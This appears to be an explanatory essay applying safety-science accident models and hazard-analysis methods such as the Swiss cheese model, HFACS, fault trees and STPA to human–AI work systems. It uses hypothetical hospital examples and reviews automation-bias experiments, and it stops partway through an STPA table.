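# Accident Models and Hazard Analysis Applied to Human–AI Work Systems

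## Accident models and human–AI work systems

Safety science studies how accidents happen and how to prevent them. Much of it rests on accident models, which are general accounts of how accidents come about. Every method for investigating or predicting accidents relies on such a model, whether or not its users notice. Engineers, psychologists and investigators developed these models in factories, aircraft, hospitals and chemical plants, mostly before AI systems did any of the work there. AI systems now do part of many such jobs, typically by sorting cases or recommending a decision that a person then acts on.

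In a hypothetical hospital, a radiologist works the night shift with an AI tool that examines every head scan and flags those that may show bleeding in the brain. Worklist software moves the flagged scans to the top of the queue, and the radiologist reads from the top. Before selling the tool, its developer ran it on thousands of stored scans with known diagnoses and counted the bleeds it caught and the false alarms it raised. Those counts measure the tool's accuracy. They do not measure whether the radiologist looks less carefully at unflagged head scans (automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough independent checking), how long chest and neck scans wait while flagged head scans go first, or what an emergency doctor does when no report arrives. Harm to patients depends on these factors as well as on the tool's accuracy.

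The analysis should therefore examine the human–AI work system, which consists of the people, AI system, other tools, procedures and organisations that together get a job done. In the imagined hospital, this includes the radiologist and the AI tool, as well as the worklist software, the emergency doctors, the rule about reading order and the company that chose how readily the tool raises a flag.

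A loss is an outcome that the people responsible for a system refuse to accept, such as a death or a wrongful decision. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when conditions around it are bad enough. For example, an urgent scan left unread for hours is a hazard because the delay kills a patient who is bleeding internally, even though it doesn't harm a stable one. A contributory factor is any decision, action or condition, at any level, that helped cause an accident, such as thin night staffing or a purchasing decision made a year earlier. A barrier is a safeguard meant to stop an error or hazard from causing harm, such as a timer that moves any scan older than an hour to the top of the reading list.

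### Safety and reliability

Reliability is the chance that a component does what its specification requires. Safety concerns losses, and a system can suffer a loss even when every component meets its specification.

Suppose forty scans are waiting one night in the imagined hospital. One is a chest scan of a patient with a torn aorta, the body's main artery, who needs surgery quickly. The tool does not examine chests. It flags six head scans, some of them false alarms, at the rate its specification allows. The radiologist reads these first and needs ten minutes for each, so the chest scan waits at least an hour. Now suppose the vendor has adjusted the tool to catch more bleeds. It does catch more, but it flags fifteen scans instead of six. The chest scan waits at least two and a half hours, and the patient dies before anyone opens it. The scanner worked, the tool performed as specified, the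 software sorted the list correctly, and the radiologist followed the procedure, yet a better score for one component made the loss more likely.

The tool could also be unreliable without being unsafe. If it crashed twice a week and the list went back to the old reading order each time, patients might be no worse off than before the hospital bought the tool.

*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025) traces this distinction to the engineer Nancy Leveson. In her account, safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from the interactions between components and can't be determined by examining each component separately. Some accidents happen without any failure, and many failures don't lead to an accident. A safety case for the radiology tool therefore needs more than the tool's test results, however good they are. The test results still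 matter, since a tool that missed half the bleeds would be dangerous in almost any department.

### Three families of accident model

The oldest family of models treats an accident as a chain of events. The best known is the domino model, proposed in the 1930s by Herbert Heinrich, an American safety engineer working from insurance data. The five dominoes are social environment and ancestry, a fault in the person, an unsafe act or condition, the accident, and the injury. Each knocks over the next, and removing any one of them prevents the injury. Heinrich focused on unsafe acts by frontline workers, to which he attributed 88% of accidents, a figure that has profoundly shaped the field, according to *A systemic approach to accident prevention*. He also proposed a fixed ratio, which companies still teach, of 29 minor injuries and 300 events without injury for every major injury. Bracco and Ivaldi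 (2023), in *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*, report two objections to the ratio: the reporting systems of the time captured minor injuries and near misses poorly, and nobody knows whether the proportions hold in every kind of workplace.

An analyst using the domino model would trace the patient's death to the unread scan, and the unread scan to a radiologist who didn't look further down the list. The analyst would then recommend instructing radiologists to look further down.

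In 1990 the psychologist James Reason moved attention to weaknesses that lie dormant in an organisation. In his Swiss cheese model, a system's barriers are slices of cheese whose holes open, close and shift, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Reason called the errors of frontline staff active failures and the deeper weaknesses, such as poor training or a flawed equipment design, latent conditions. One latent condition can produce many different frontline errors, so Wong and Pawlicki think repairing it is more effective than dealing with the errors one by one. In the imagined hospital, the latent condition is a decision, made months before the death, to let a flag for one disease set the reading order for all diseases.

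The third family looks at interaction across a whole system, and three people did most to shape it.

- Jens Rasmussen, in 1997, described safety as a problem of control shared among levels that run from government through regulators and company management down to the work itself. People at every level economise on effort and cost, each sensibly enough by local standards, and together they wear the safeguards away.
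- Leveson, in 2004, published STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats accidents as failures to enforce limits on a system's behaviour. Those who direct the work need a correct picture of its state and the means to change it, and a loss can follow when they lack either.
- Erik Hollnagel, also in 2004, argued that success and failure have the same origin. People constantly adjust their work to the conditions they meet. Usually the adjustments get the job done, but now and then the ordinary variation in several activities combines into an outcome nobody expected.

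In all three, causes can run in more than one direction. Wong and Pawlicki give an example from radiation oncology, the treatment of cancer with radiation. A staff member does something unsafe, partly because managers wrote a flawed procedure. But the procedure stayed flawed partly because staff had under-reported earlier incidents of the same kind, so neither the unsafe act nor the flawed procedure is the root cause. The imagined hospital could easily contain a similar loop. If radiologists skip past false alarms without logging them, the tool appears to cause no trouble, and the manager has no reason to revisit the reading order.

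The choice of accident model also changes the remedy. An analyst who sees accidents as chains of events and barriers will tend to add another check. Wong and Pawlicki point out that a second physicist who reviews a treatment plan in an overloaded clinic works under the same time pressure as the first, and may miss the same item. When the second check catches something, staff seldom note in routine operations that the first check missed it.

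Scholars divide the families differently. Bracco and Ivaldi use the three given here. So do *Systems Thinking Accident Analysis Models* (2022), a review that calls them sequential, epidemiological and systemic, and *TRAM*, a recent paper on telecommunications accidents, which adds that the families arose in that order. Wong and Pawlicki recognise only two families and place Reason with Heinrich because they see both as depicting a linear process. By contrast, *What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us about accident causation?*, a 2019 review by Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, counts a method built on Reason's model as systemic. The disagreement is partly about Reason himself, who recognised both the need for a non-linear view of accidents in complex systems and the difficulty of taking one. Bracco and Ivaldi hold that no model suits every system, and that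 the older linear models may still serve perfectly well where the work itself is linear, as on a simple assembly line.

### Before a loss and after one

An accident model explains accidents in general. To analyze a particular hospital, an analyst also needs a method, and methods differ in when analysts can use them. After a loss, the analyst knows the outcome and usually has a body of evidence, but is prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how far anyone could have foreseen what happened. Before a loss, the analyst has only a design or a working practice to examine, and must find ways it could lead to harm that have not yet occurred. Analysis before a loss is often more useful for a new AI tool, because the hospital can act on the findings before a patient dies.

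Analysts using Leveson's model can apply STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to look for hazards in advance and CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) to explain an accident that has already happened. The International Civil Aviation Organization's guidance on STPA, ICAO (2024), describes the method as proactive. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) lists the causes besides broken components that STPA helps an analyst consider, including human decisions, software design defects, organisational pressures and conflicts between controllers. In the imagined hospital, an analyst would hope to use STPA to find problems such as the conflict between catching bleeds early and reading chest scans in time.

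The table below includes five other methods. Fault tree analysis works down from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could produce it. HFACS, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, turns Reason's model into a list of categories for coding accident reports. AcciMap places contributory factors on Rasmussen's levels and draws the links between them. Hollnagel developed FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method. EAST-BL, the "broken links" form of Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork, maps work as networks.

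| Method | Model behind it | Question the analyst asks | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | Event chain | Which combinations of failures could produce this event? | Mostly before |
| HFACS | Reason's Swiss cheese model | Which kinds of error, poor supervision and organisational weakness played a part? | After |
| AcciMap | Rasmussen's levels of control | Which decisions and conditions at each level contributed, and how do they connect? | Mostly after |
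| STPA | Leveson's STAMP | Which instructions or decisions could create a hazard, and why might someone give them? | Before |
| CAST | Leveson's STAMP | Why did the existing controls not prevent this loss? | After |
| FRAM | Hollnagel's functional resonance | How can ordinary variation in several activities combine? | Both |
| EAST-BL | Work as linked networks of tasks, people and information | What happens if this link fails? | Mostly before |

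### How widely analysts use the systemic methods

Hulme and colleagues made the most thorough count for the early decades. They searched four databases for journal articles from January 1990 to July 2018 that applied HFACS, AcciMap, CAST or FRAM to real accidents, and found 73. Of these, 43 used HFACS, 20 AcciMap, six CAST and four FRAM. The HFACS papers covered 5,965 accidents, though that total counts one set of 523 twice because two papers used the same air force records. By contrast, 17 of the 20 AcciMap papers each analysed a single event, such as a ferry disaster or an outbreak of contaminated drinking water. If Reason's model is classed as an event-chain model, as Wong and Pawlicki class it, the HFACS papers based on it no longer count as systems thinking, which leaves 30 papers in 28 years.

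The figures for CAST and FRAM are small partly because Hulme and colleagues excluded studies without a documented accident. Their initial search found 62 papers that referred to STAMP, but most were excluded because they looked for hazards in advance. Reviews with broader criteria found many more papers. Tian and Caponecchia (2020), in *Using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) in Aviation Safety*, identified 108 papers on FRAM. The literature review *Systems theoretic accident model and process (STAMP)* covered 121 documents on Leveson's model and its methods. *Systems Thinking Accident Analysis Models* accepted forward-looking studies but still included only 63 papers up to October 2021: 25 on AcciMap, 22 on FRAM (16 of them forward-looking) and 16 on STAMP. Output rose from 2016.

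Later reviews cover single industries. *Comprehensive literature review of systemic safety analysis* analysed 76 papers from 2015 to 2024 on system-theoretic methods in shipping, and *The functional resonance analysis method in healthcare*, by Lounsbury, Pickup and colleagues, examined 33 FRAM studies. Porter, Dabkowski and colleagues (2025) set out to build on the count by Hulme and colleagues, but their review, *An analysis of systemic incident investigation methodologies applied in serious injury or fatality events*, kept only five papers. That figure is poor evidence that the growth has reversed, because they included only serious injuries and deaths in industry, and their abstract and methods section give different search dates.

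Publications are also a weak guide to practice. Patriarca and colleagues (2021), in *The past and present of System-Theoretic Accident Model And Processes (STAMP)*, found no visible industry involvement in most of the papers they surveyed, and not every paper reported all the steps of the analysis. Health service staff interviewed for *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* described root cause analysis, an older method that traces a line of events, as still dominant in many Australian states and territories, while participants from other countries also mentioned FRAM and STAMP. Aviation regulators have shown more interest in the newer methods, as in the ICAO guidance and the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (2024).

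Using a systemic method does not guarantee a systemic analysis. In the AcciMap studies that Hulme and colleagues could compare, analysts found an average of 13.4 contributory factors at the level of physical processes and people's actions, and 3.2 at the level of government. The HFACS studies showed a similar pattern. Weighted by study size, skill-based errors appeared in 53.5% of accidents and problems of organisational climate in 8.9%. Hulme and colleagues suspect that this pattern reflects what information analysts can get more than how accidents happen, which seems right. Investigations of accidents involving AI could have the same problem. An investigator in the imagined hospital would have minute-by-minute records of what the radiologist opened, but perhaps nothing on why the vendor changed the tool's settings.

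The accidents in Hulme and colleagues' tables come from ships, trains, mines, aircraft and water supplies, and none is listed as involving an AI system. However, Hulme and colleagues expected advanced automation to expose further flaws in the methods.

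## Layers of defence and the human reviewer as a barrier

Organisations that let an AI system recommend decisions often have a person approve them. In Reason's Swiss cheese model, that person is a barrier, one slice among several. A pharmacist who approves doses proposed by an AI system is such a barrier, as was the safety operator in the automated test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

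The defensive layers in Reason (2000) include engineered devices such as alarms, people such as anaesthetists and pilots, and procedures. These layers mostly work very well. After an accident, an investigator using the model asks how each defence failed, and then why.

Suppose the pharmacy of the imagined hospital uses an AI system that proposes a dose for every prescription. A pharmacist approves or changes each dose, and a nurse gives the drug. One evening the AI proposes an adult's dose for a child and the pharmacist approves it. The approval is an active failure, and the latent condition is a screen that shows the proposed dose in large type while the patient's weight is two clicks away. A manager could have found and changed that screen during the months it was in use before the child arrived.

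### HFACS and the definition of a hole

The model became popular without anyone specifying what the holes are in daily operations. In *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (HFACS), Shappell and Wiegmann (2000) tried to define them for aviation. They drew their first categories from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents and refined them with data from the army, the air force and civil aviation. HFACS has four levels, from the act closest to the accident up to the organisation. The right-hand column below applies them to the invented pharmacy.

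| Level | Categories | Example in the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based, decision and perceptual errors; routine and exceptional violations | The pharmacist approves a dose without opening the patient's record, as everyone on the shift does |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Adverse mental or physiological states; physical or mental limitations; poor crew coordination; poor personal readiness | Fatigue, or complacency after weeks without a wrong dose |
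| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision; planned inappropriate operations; failure to correct a known problem; supervisory violations | The shift manager knows that staff skip the record and lets them continue |
| Organisational influences | Resource management; organisational climate; operational process | The hospital cuts pharmacy staff because it has bought the AI system |

The categories lead an investigator to examine higher levels of the organisation. A routine violation is, by definition, a habit that people in authority tolerate, so an investigator who finds one has to look for the supervisor who failed to enforce the rule. One accident can also involve failures at several levels. In 1972 the crew of an airliner over the Florida Everglades became absorbed in a burnt-out indicator light. The autopilot's altitude hold had accidentally disengaged, nobody was watching the altitude,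 and the aircraft descended into the swamp. Shappell and Wiegmann classify the fixation on the light as a skill-based error and the failure to assign one crew member to fly the aircraft as poor crew coordination.

HFACS has no obvious place for an AI system's mistake, because all four levels describe human failures. An analyst would probably treat the mistake as HFACS treats visual illusions. When a pilot flies into dark water because an illusion made the aircraft seem higher than it was, HFACS counts the pilot's response as the error, not the illusion. By the same rule, the unsafe act in the pharmacy is the pharmacist's approval, not the AI's wrong dose. The analyst could record the AI at the top level, as unsuitable equipment that the hospital bought, but only if the investigator looked into the purchase. An analyst who coded a hundred such incidents could easily record a hundred pharmacist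 errors and very little about the vendor.

### Fault trees, bow-ties and FMEA

Engineers can also represent a checker in a fault tree. For a wrong dose to leave the pharmacy, the AI must propose it and the pharmacist must approve it, so the analyst joins the two events with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and the pharmacist misses 10% of its errors, 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, of prescriptions leave with a wrong dose. The 10% must be the rate at which the pharmacist misses this AI's errors, which may be much higher than the rate at which pharmacists miss errors in general.

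A bow-tie diagram puts the loss of control in the middle, with causes on the left, consequences on the right and barriers along the lines between them. The pharmacist is a barrier on the left, before the wrong dose leaves the pharmacy. A nurse who notices that the child is drowsy and limits the harm is a barrier on the right. Analysts can also note beside each barrier what weakens it, such as a queue of 300 prescriptions. Many bow-ties contain no numbers.

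Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts. The analyst lists each way a component could fail and what would follow. In a common version, the analyst also scores severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three scores. The analyst then accounts for the pharmacist mainly through the detection score. With severity 9 and frequency 5, a detection score of 2 gives 90 and a score of 6 gives 270, so the ranking of the AI's errors depends heavily on how well the analyst thinks the pharmacist will check. FMEA also normally takes one failure at a time, which makes it easy to overlook that the AI's output may change how the pharmacist checks.

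### Why layers do not simply multiply

In this invented example, an AI proposes 1,000 doses and gets 50 wrong. A pharmacist who works out each dose before looking at the AI's proposal catches 90% of the errors, so 5 pass. A pharmacist who sees the proposal first and is swayed by it catches 50%, so 25 pass. A description of the system would list the same AI and a single reviewer in both cases, but five times as many wrong doses reach the ward in the second.

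Now the hospital adds a second pharmacist with the same catch rate as the first. The number of errors that pass both is:

50 × (chance that the first misses an error) × (chance that the second misses it, given that the first did)

If the second pharmacist's misses are independent of the first's, the last term is the second pharmacist's overall miss rate. If both pharmacists miss exactly the same errors, it is 1.

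| Reviewers | One reviewer | Two, with unrelated misses | Two, with the same misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge independently of the AI (catch 90%) | 5 errors pass | 0.5 | 5 |
| Swayed by the AI (catch 50%) | 25 errors pass | 12.5 | 25 |

The hospital might measure each pharmacist separately, find that each catches 90% of errors, and report a rate of one error per 2,000 doses to its board, but the true rate could be ten times higher.

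This can happen even if the pharmacists don't influence each other. Perhaps 45 of the 50 errors are obvious to any pharmacist, while the other 5 involve a rare drug interaction missing from the reference software they both use. Each pharmacist alone catches 90% of the errors, and the second catches none that the first missed. Shared software, training and time pressure, and a shared view of the AI's answer, all make holes line up. The cheese image can mislead here because *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes as opening and closing at random, so that they line up by chance.

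A second check can also fail when the person who sees the problem has no power to act on it. Shappell and Wiegmann recount the 1982 crash of an airliner into the Potomac River near Washington. The first officer said that the engine instruments did not look normal, but he could not stop the take-off. The captain repeatedly rebuffed him, and the aircraft took off in icing conditions with too little thrust. People may also check less carefully when they know that a colleague will check. If each pharmacist's catch rate fell from 90% to 70% as a result, 4.5 errors would pass even if their misses were unrelated, only slightly fewer than one careful pharmacist working alone would miss.

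### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can test whether real reviewers resemble the independent pharmacist or the swayed one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of automation bias: overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it, and acting on wrong advice. Experimenters have mostly measured the second.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of AI training, including practice in judging AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got versions with deliberate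 errors in three of the six cases. The average diagnostic score was 84.9% with the unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

No group in that trial worked without AI, so the gap reflects both the harm done by bad advice and the loss of good advice. A physician who ignored every flawed recommendation would still have scored worse than a colleague who was given the right answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline without AI. Wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline, which is better evidence of harm from the advice itself.

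The largest effects come from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, highlights an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The AI's suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. If those figures held in the invented pharmacy, about 27 of the 50 errors would get past a very experienced reviewer and 40 past a beginner. They probably don't transfer so directly, because the AI was simulated and the experimenters used the first ten cases to build the readers' trust in it.

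In a pathology experiment, experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI support. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that in 67 of 560 AI-supported assessments, the experts changed their estimate to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. They corrected a wrong judgment 29 times and abandoned a right one 38 times, so on that threshold the advice did slightly more harm than good. Under time pressure, they still abandoned a right judgment in about 7% of assessments, but the resulting errors were larger. These figures are only descriptive because the sample was too small after filtering for the planned statistical tests. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so using it in a fault tree as the probability that an expert accepts a wrong answer would understate that probability.

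Reviewers can also reject AI advice that is correct. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. In the pharmacy example, 950 of the 1,000 doses are right, so a pharmacist who wrongly changed 1% of those would introduce nine or ten new errors, more than the five that an independent reviewer lets through. The Swiss cheese model cannot represent these new errors because it treats each layer only as a barrier to existing hazards.

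Several conditions seem to affect how easily people go along with a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants did an annotation task. They were less likely to correct an erroneous AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they thought well of AI. Experience helps, as it did in mammography. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a strong protective effect of more advanced training in a breast-imaging simulation with 20 residents (odds ratio 0.09), although the sample was small and the residents read text descriptions rather than images. Showing the AI's reasoning is a less dependable remedy. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a biased AI answer often failed to improve physicians' own diagnoses or made them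 worse, and access to the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The study's confidence interval runs from about 6 to nearly 5,900, so it supports a direction but gives almost no information about size. Work on software agents raises a related worry that an agent's explanation can influence the reviewer who is supposed to check it.

The evidence for automation bias is weaker when professionals do their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not, though these counts are approximate because its breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. Five of the positive studies recruited participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them problems in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether an offender would reoffend. When experts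 worked on tasks that matched their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in actual clinics, supports the same conclusion. It compared the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot with those of doctors whose patients had not. A classifier could barely tell them apart, and there was no significant difference in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but weaker evidence on whether they would have noticed a wrong answer, because the trial did not plant any.

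The experiments suggest that a 90% catch rate is optimistic for a reviewer who sees the AI's answer first, at least on hard cases, but they don't provide a rate that a hospital could use as its own. The pharmacy should instead add known errors to the pharmacist's ordinary queue, with a safeguard to stop them before they reach a patient, and count how many the pharmacist misses. If it plans to count a second pharmacist as added protection, it should test both pharmacists together in the same way.

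### Fit between people, organisation and AI as a risk variable

Some researchers want the human side to appear in the risk equation itself. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, a paper from December, start from the traditional definition of risk:

R = {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}, for i = 1 to n

Here each s is an accident scenario, f is its likelihood and c its consequences. In a targeted review of standards and research they found no risk expression with an explicit term for how people, technology and organisation work together. They therefore add one, socio-technical alignment, or STA:

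R = STA × {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}

STA ranges from just above 0 to 2. A value below 1 means the parts fit well and reduce risk, 1 means no effect, and a value above 1 means a poor fit amplifies risk. STA depends on technical alignment, such as how clearly the AI's limits are communicated; human alignment, such as the operator's competence and trust; and organisational alignment, such as training and safety culture. All three must be good for STA to fall below 1.

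Flehmig and colleagues examine a system for fuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, which gives control-room operators time to act before an automatic emergency shutdown. They compare a simple design with one that adds a monitor for the AI and a check on its input data. Under the traditional equation, the extra components lower risk by reducing missed warnings. Taking STA into account makes the result less certain, because operators may not understand the monitor, the job becomes more complex, and someone has to decide what to do when the AI, the monitor and an experienced operator disagree. An added layer of protection may therefore raise the overall risk.

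Nobody has tested STA. Flehmig and colleagues calculated no value for it in the hydrogen case, a qualitative illustration that they write falls short of formal validation. They do not say how to combine or weight the three components. The scale is also hard to justify. If the × sign means ordinary multiplication (they say only that it indicates interaction), a poor fit can at most double the risk, but in the invented pharmacy, a pharmacist swayed by the AI let through five times as many errors as an independent one. An analyst could represent that change without a new variable by putting the right catch rate into f. Flehmig and colleagues accept that the traditional equation can capture such influences implicitly, but they fear that analysts will neglect them. For now, STA is more useful for reminding analysts to ask about training, trust and workload than for calculating risk.

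### Are layered models too sequential?

Hollnagel, Leveson and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker have criticised the Swiss cheese model as sequential. They argue that an arrow passing through one slice after another suggests a line of causes and leaves out the interactions between them. In the pharmacy, for example, each slice alters the next. The AI's good record makes the pharmacist less watchful, and the hospital takes the lack of reported errors as a reason to cut staff, which leaves the pharmacist even less time to check. Other critics object that the model doesn't explain how the holes come to line up, or that investigators who apply it too rigidly blame everything on senior management.

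Reason and colleagues replied that they had meant the picture to show several factors from different levels of a system coming together, not a sequence in time, and that they had not designed it as a detailed method of analysis.

Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, examined the question using the derailment of an express train near Grayrigg in north-west England on 23 February 2007. The train derailed at a set of points, killing one passenger and seriously injuring 30 other people. The bars that held the movable rails in position had failed one after another. A track manager had volunteered to combine an inspection of the points with another task on 18 February, but forgot to inspect them. The maintenance records showed the inspection as complete, and nobody at a review meeting the next day noticed the omission.

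The missed inspection was one of several human checks. Inspectors had reported no defects in five routine checks between 14 January and 11 February. One of the joints failed again at some time in those weeks, so it isn't possible to say how many of the checks missed an existing fault. But Underwood and Waterson's chart of the accident includes the difficulty of seeing that the nuts were working loose, which would have been the same for every inspector. Because the five visual checks shared this weakness, they were far from independent barriers.

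Underwood and Waterson analysed the official accident report using three methods: AcciMap, Leveson's STAMP (in the form of CAST), and a model that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) developed from Swiss cheese. All three led them to examine the whole system, from the track to the regulator. The ATSB chart fitted maintenance policy, restricted track access, staffing and the missed inspection on a single page and linked them with arrows. The STAMP analysis covered the relations between parts of the system more fully, but it took about twice as long and was spread over several documents. Underwood and Waterson concluded that the Swiss cheese model remains viable and that the newer methods evolved from it.

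The defence is reasonable but narrower than it sounds. They tested the ATSB's modified version of the Swiss cheese model, which takes its chart format from AcciMap, and the arrows on that chart supply much of what critics say the Swiss cheese model lacks. One researcher did both the ATSB and STAMP analyses, the other did the AcciMap, and they settled differences by discussion, so the comparison can't show what separate investigators would have found. It does show that an investigator who starts from layers can go on to analyse interactions if the method requires it.

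Even so, the ATSB and AcciMap charts left out how missing feedback had affected managers' decisions, which STAMP requires the analyst to examine. In the pharmacy, an analyst could complete a layered chart without asking whether anyone tells the pharmacist which approved doses turned out to be wrong. Without that feedback, the pharmacist has little basis for deciding how far to trust the next dose.

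## Analysing control and feedback with STPA

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson (2004) took from systems theory four things that every controller needs: a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process, and a way to find out what state the process is in. A pharmacist who reviews an AI's doses has the first three, since the pharmacist wants safe doses, can change an unsafe one, and has some idea of how often the AI errs. But a pharmacist who never learns which approved doses were wrong cannot check that idea, and so lacks the feedback that Leveson treats as essential to safety.

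In STAMP, the accident model that Leveson built on these conditions, a controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. It sends control actions, meaning instructions or decisions, to the process below it and receives feedback in return. It chooses its actions using its process model, which is the state it assumes the process is in. In a computer, this model consists of stored values that the computer acts on.

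Thomas (2024) illustrates the control loop with a spacecraft landing. The lander's legs vibrate as they unfold, and the vibration sets off the touchdown signal while the craft is still in the air. The computer wrongly registers a landing and shuts off the thrusters, and the lander crashes. Leveson gives much the same explanation for the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, in which every component did what its designers had planned.

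STAMP attributes such losses to missing or unenforced constraints on the system's behaviour. In a chemical reactor that Leveson describes, water must flow to the condenser whenever catalyst enters the reactor, so the software must open the water valve before the catalyst valve. An engineer could test both valves, find that they work, and still miss software that opens them in the wrong order. Adding a backup doesn't always help. In flight tests of an experimental NASA aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem came from the system that managed the redundancy.

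A person who supervises automation needs a model of the automation as well as a model of the process. In 1995 a pilot approaching Cali in Colombia typed R into the flight computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo, because R was its label on the chart. The computer used R for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and turned the aircraft towards mountains. Leveson argues that software that only advises a person still controls the process indirectly, so its errors can cause accidents too. She therefore rejects the common argument that such software isn't safety-critical.

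### Step one: losses and hazards

STPA uses this model to look for potential causes of accidents in advance. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps: name the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify the unsafe control actions, and explain how each one could occur.

Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, took all four steps for an AI that examines medical images. The AI proposes a diagnosis and explains it, and a clinician makes the final decision. They named four losses: harm to the patient, delayed or incorrect treatment decisions, inaccurate or unreliable diagnoses, and loss of the clinician's trust in the system. They then listed five hazards:

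- The clinician relies too heavily on the system.
- The clinician is biased against the algorithm's advice.
- The system's explanations are inconsistent or unclear.
- Communication between clinician and system breaks down.
- The clinician's understanding does not match the system's output.

Most of these are not hazards under Leveson and Thomas's definition, which requires a hazard to be a state of the whole system. They give "operator is distracted" as an example of a cause that analysts mistake for a hazard, and over-reliance is the same type of cause. A properly stated hazard for an invented skin clinic that uses such an AI would be "the clinic's records list a patient's melanoma as a harmless mole", followed by the losses it can lead to. A patient with this error in their record may go untreated until the melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, has spread.

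The wording affects which causes the analyst finds. Over-reliance is only one possible cause of the wrong entry. A clinician could also make it by dismissing a correct warning, or the software could file the image under another patient's name. An analyst who starts from the wrong entry, rather than from over-reliance, has a reason to look for all of these causes.

The analyst next reverses each hazard to get a constraint. The clinic's records must not list a melanoma as harmless, and if they do, the clinic must detect the error and recall the patient. Staff can check both requirements against biopsy results. Nobody can check Hagiwara and colleagues' first constraint, that the clinician must not rely too heavily on the system, until someone decides how much reliance is too much.

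### Step two: the control structure

A control structure is a diagram that shows who or what directs whom, and what feedback the controllers receive. Controllers with more authority go higher up, control actions run downwards and feedback runs upwards. An arrow from a manager to a nurse means only that the manager can give an instruction. The nurse may not receive it, or may have a good reason to ignore it, and the analyst examines both possibilities in later steps.

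Hagiwara and colleagues' diagram centres on the clinician, the AI system and the system's explanation module. Imaging equipment supplies the image. The clinician runs the system, can ask it for clarification, verifies its output and makes the final diagnosis, which leads to treatment. The system returns a diagnosis and the module returns an explanation. Hagiwara and colleagues marked the clinician's check and the explanation module as places where a process model could go wrong.

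They identified five control actions:

- The system provides a diagnosis.
- The clinician requests clarification.
- The explanation module explains the diagnosis.
- The clinician verifies the diagnosis.
- The clinician makes the final decision.

Whether an AI's advice counts as a control action is debatable. The clinician has authority over the AI, so by the *STPA Handbook*'s conventions the proposed diagnosis looks more like feedback. Leveson's point about indirect control supports treating it as a control action, as Hagiwara and colleagues did. Leveson and Thomas think a labelling mistake usually matters little, because an analyst who labels a control action as feedback will still find the same problem in step four.

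The boundary of the analysis matters more. Hagiwara and colleagues drew the imaging equipment, the treatment and the patient only for context, and they excluded poor data and algorithm failures. This limited the analysis to the interaction between clinician and AI, but it also left out later outcomes. If a biopsy shows that the AI was wrong, both the clinician and the vendor need to know. If the analysis included the patient's treatment, analysts would have to examine how the biopsy result reaches them.

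### Step three: unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is an instruction or decision that creates a hazard because it is given, withheld, mistimed, or stopped too soon or too late. The analyst checks each control action for all of these possibilities. The table shows this check for one action from the diagnosis study, "the clinician verifies the diagnosis", with invented examples from the skin clinic.

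| How the action is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
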